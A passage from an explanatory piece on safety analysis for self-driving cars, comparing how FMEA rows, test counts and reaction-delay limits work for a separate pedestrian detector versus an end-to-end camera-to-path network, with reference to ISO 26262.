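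The rows also become less independent, because "yield to pedestrians", "stop at red lights" and "keep to the lane" all describe the same path from the same network. A poor path can violate all three, and one weakness in the training data can affect each.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian for a dangerously long time in 1 approach in 1,000, and the car then fails to yield in 1 in 100 of those cases. Testers who count misses need about 10,000 approaches to observe ten, while testers who can only count failures to yield lose that early warning and need about a million approaches to observe ten.

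Teams can recover part of this warning by measuring how close the car comes to failing. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its lane 30 metres ahead. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 12 metres to stop, so it can start braking up to 1.6 seconds after the pedestrian steps out and still stop in time. A version that responds after 0.2 seconds and one that responds after 1.5 seconds would both pass a test that only records collisions. The worksheet should therefore set a limit on the delay, as in the example below.

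| Column | Separate detector | Camera-to-path network |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Detect pedestrians within 50 metres | Yield to a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, at 40 km/h |
| Failure mode | No box around the pedestrian for more than 0.5 seconds | Car starts to brake more than 0.5 seconds after the pedestrian steps out |
| Effect | Depends on the planner | Less room to stop, and a collision if the delay exceeds 1.6 seconds |
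| Possible causes | Training images, labels, confidence threshold | The same kinds of training fault, a wrong forecast, or a planner that gives the pedestrian too little weight |
| Test | Labelled recordings | Simulator or test track |
| Control | Second type of sensor, retraining | Independent emergency braking, retraining |

The right-hand column is a valid FMEA row with a clear failure and effect. But the list of causes is much broader, and testing takes more work because each scene needs a simulation or a test track. The function is also close to an entry in the whole car's hazard analysis, so the FMEA adds little unless the team describes specific scenes and sets limits like these.

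In 2017, Salay and colleagues concluded that analysing the failures of a learned component requires nothing new, but they also recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. These views are compatible because the first concerns a component within an architecture that people designed. Salay and colleagues wrote that when one network replaces the whole architecture, the level of individual units "no longer exists". They counted 75 software development techniques in the standard, 34 of which apply at that level.

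They also warned that end-to-end learning can need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. To see roughly why, suppose a car has five functions, each with ten important situations. Separate components need examples of 50 situations, but those situations can combine in 100,000 ways. A network doesn't have to train on every combination, because it can generalise. But a team that tests only the whole car still has to choose scenes for "yield to pedestrians" from all those combinations, and it can't use separate tests of each function to narrow them down.
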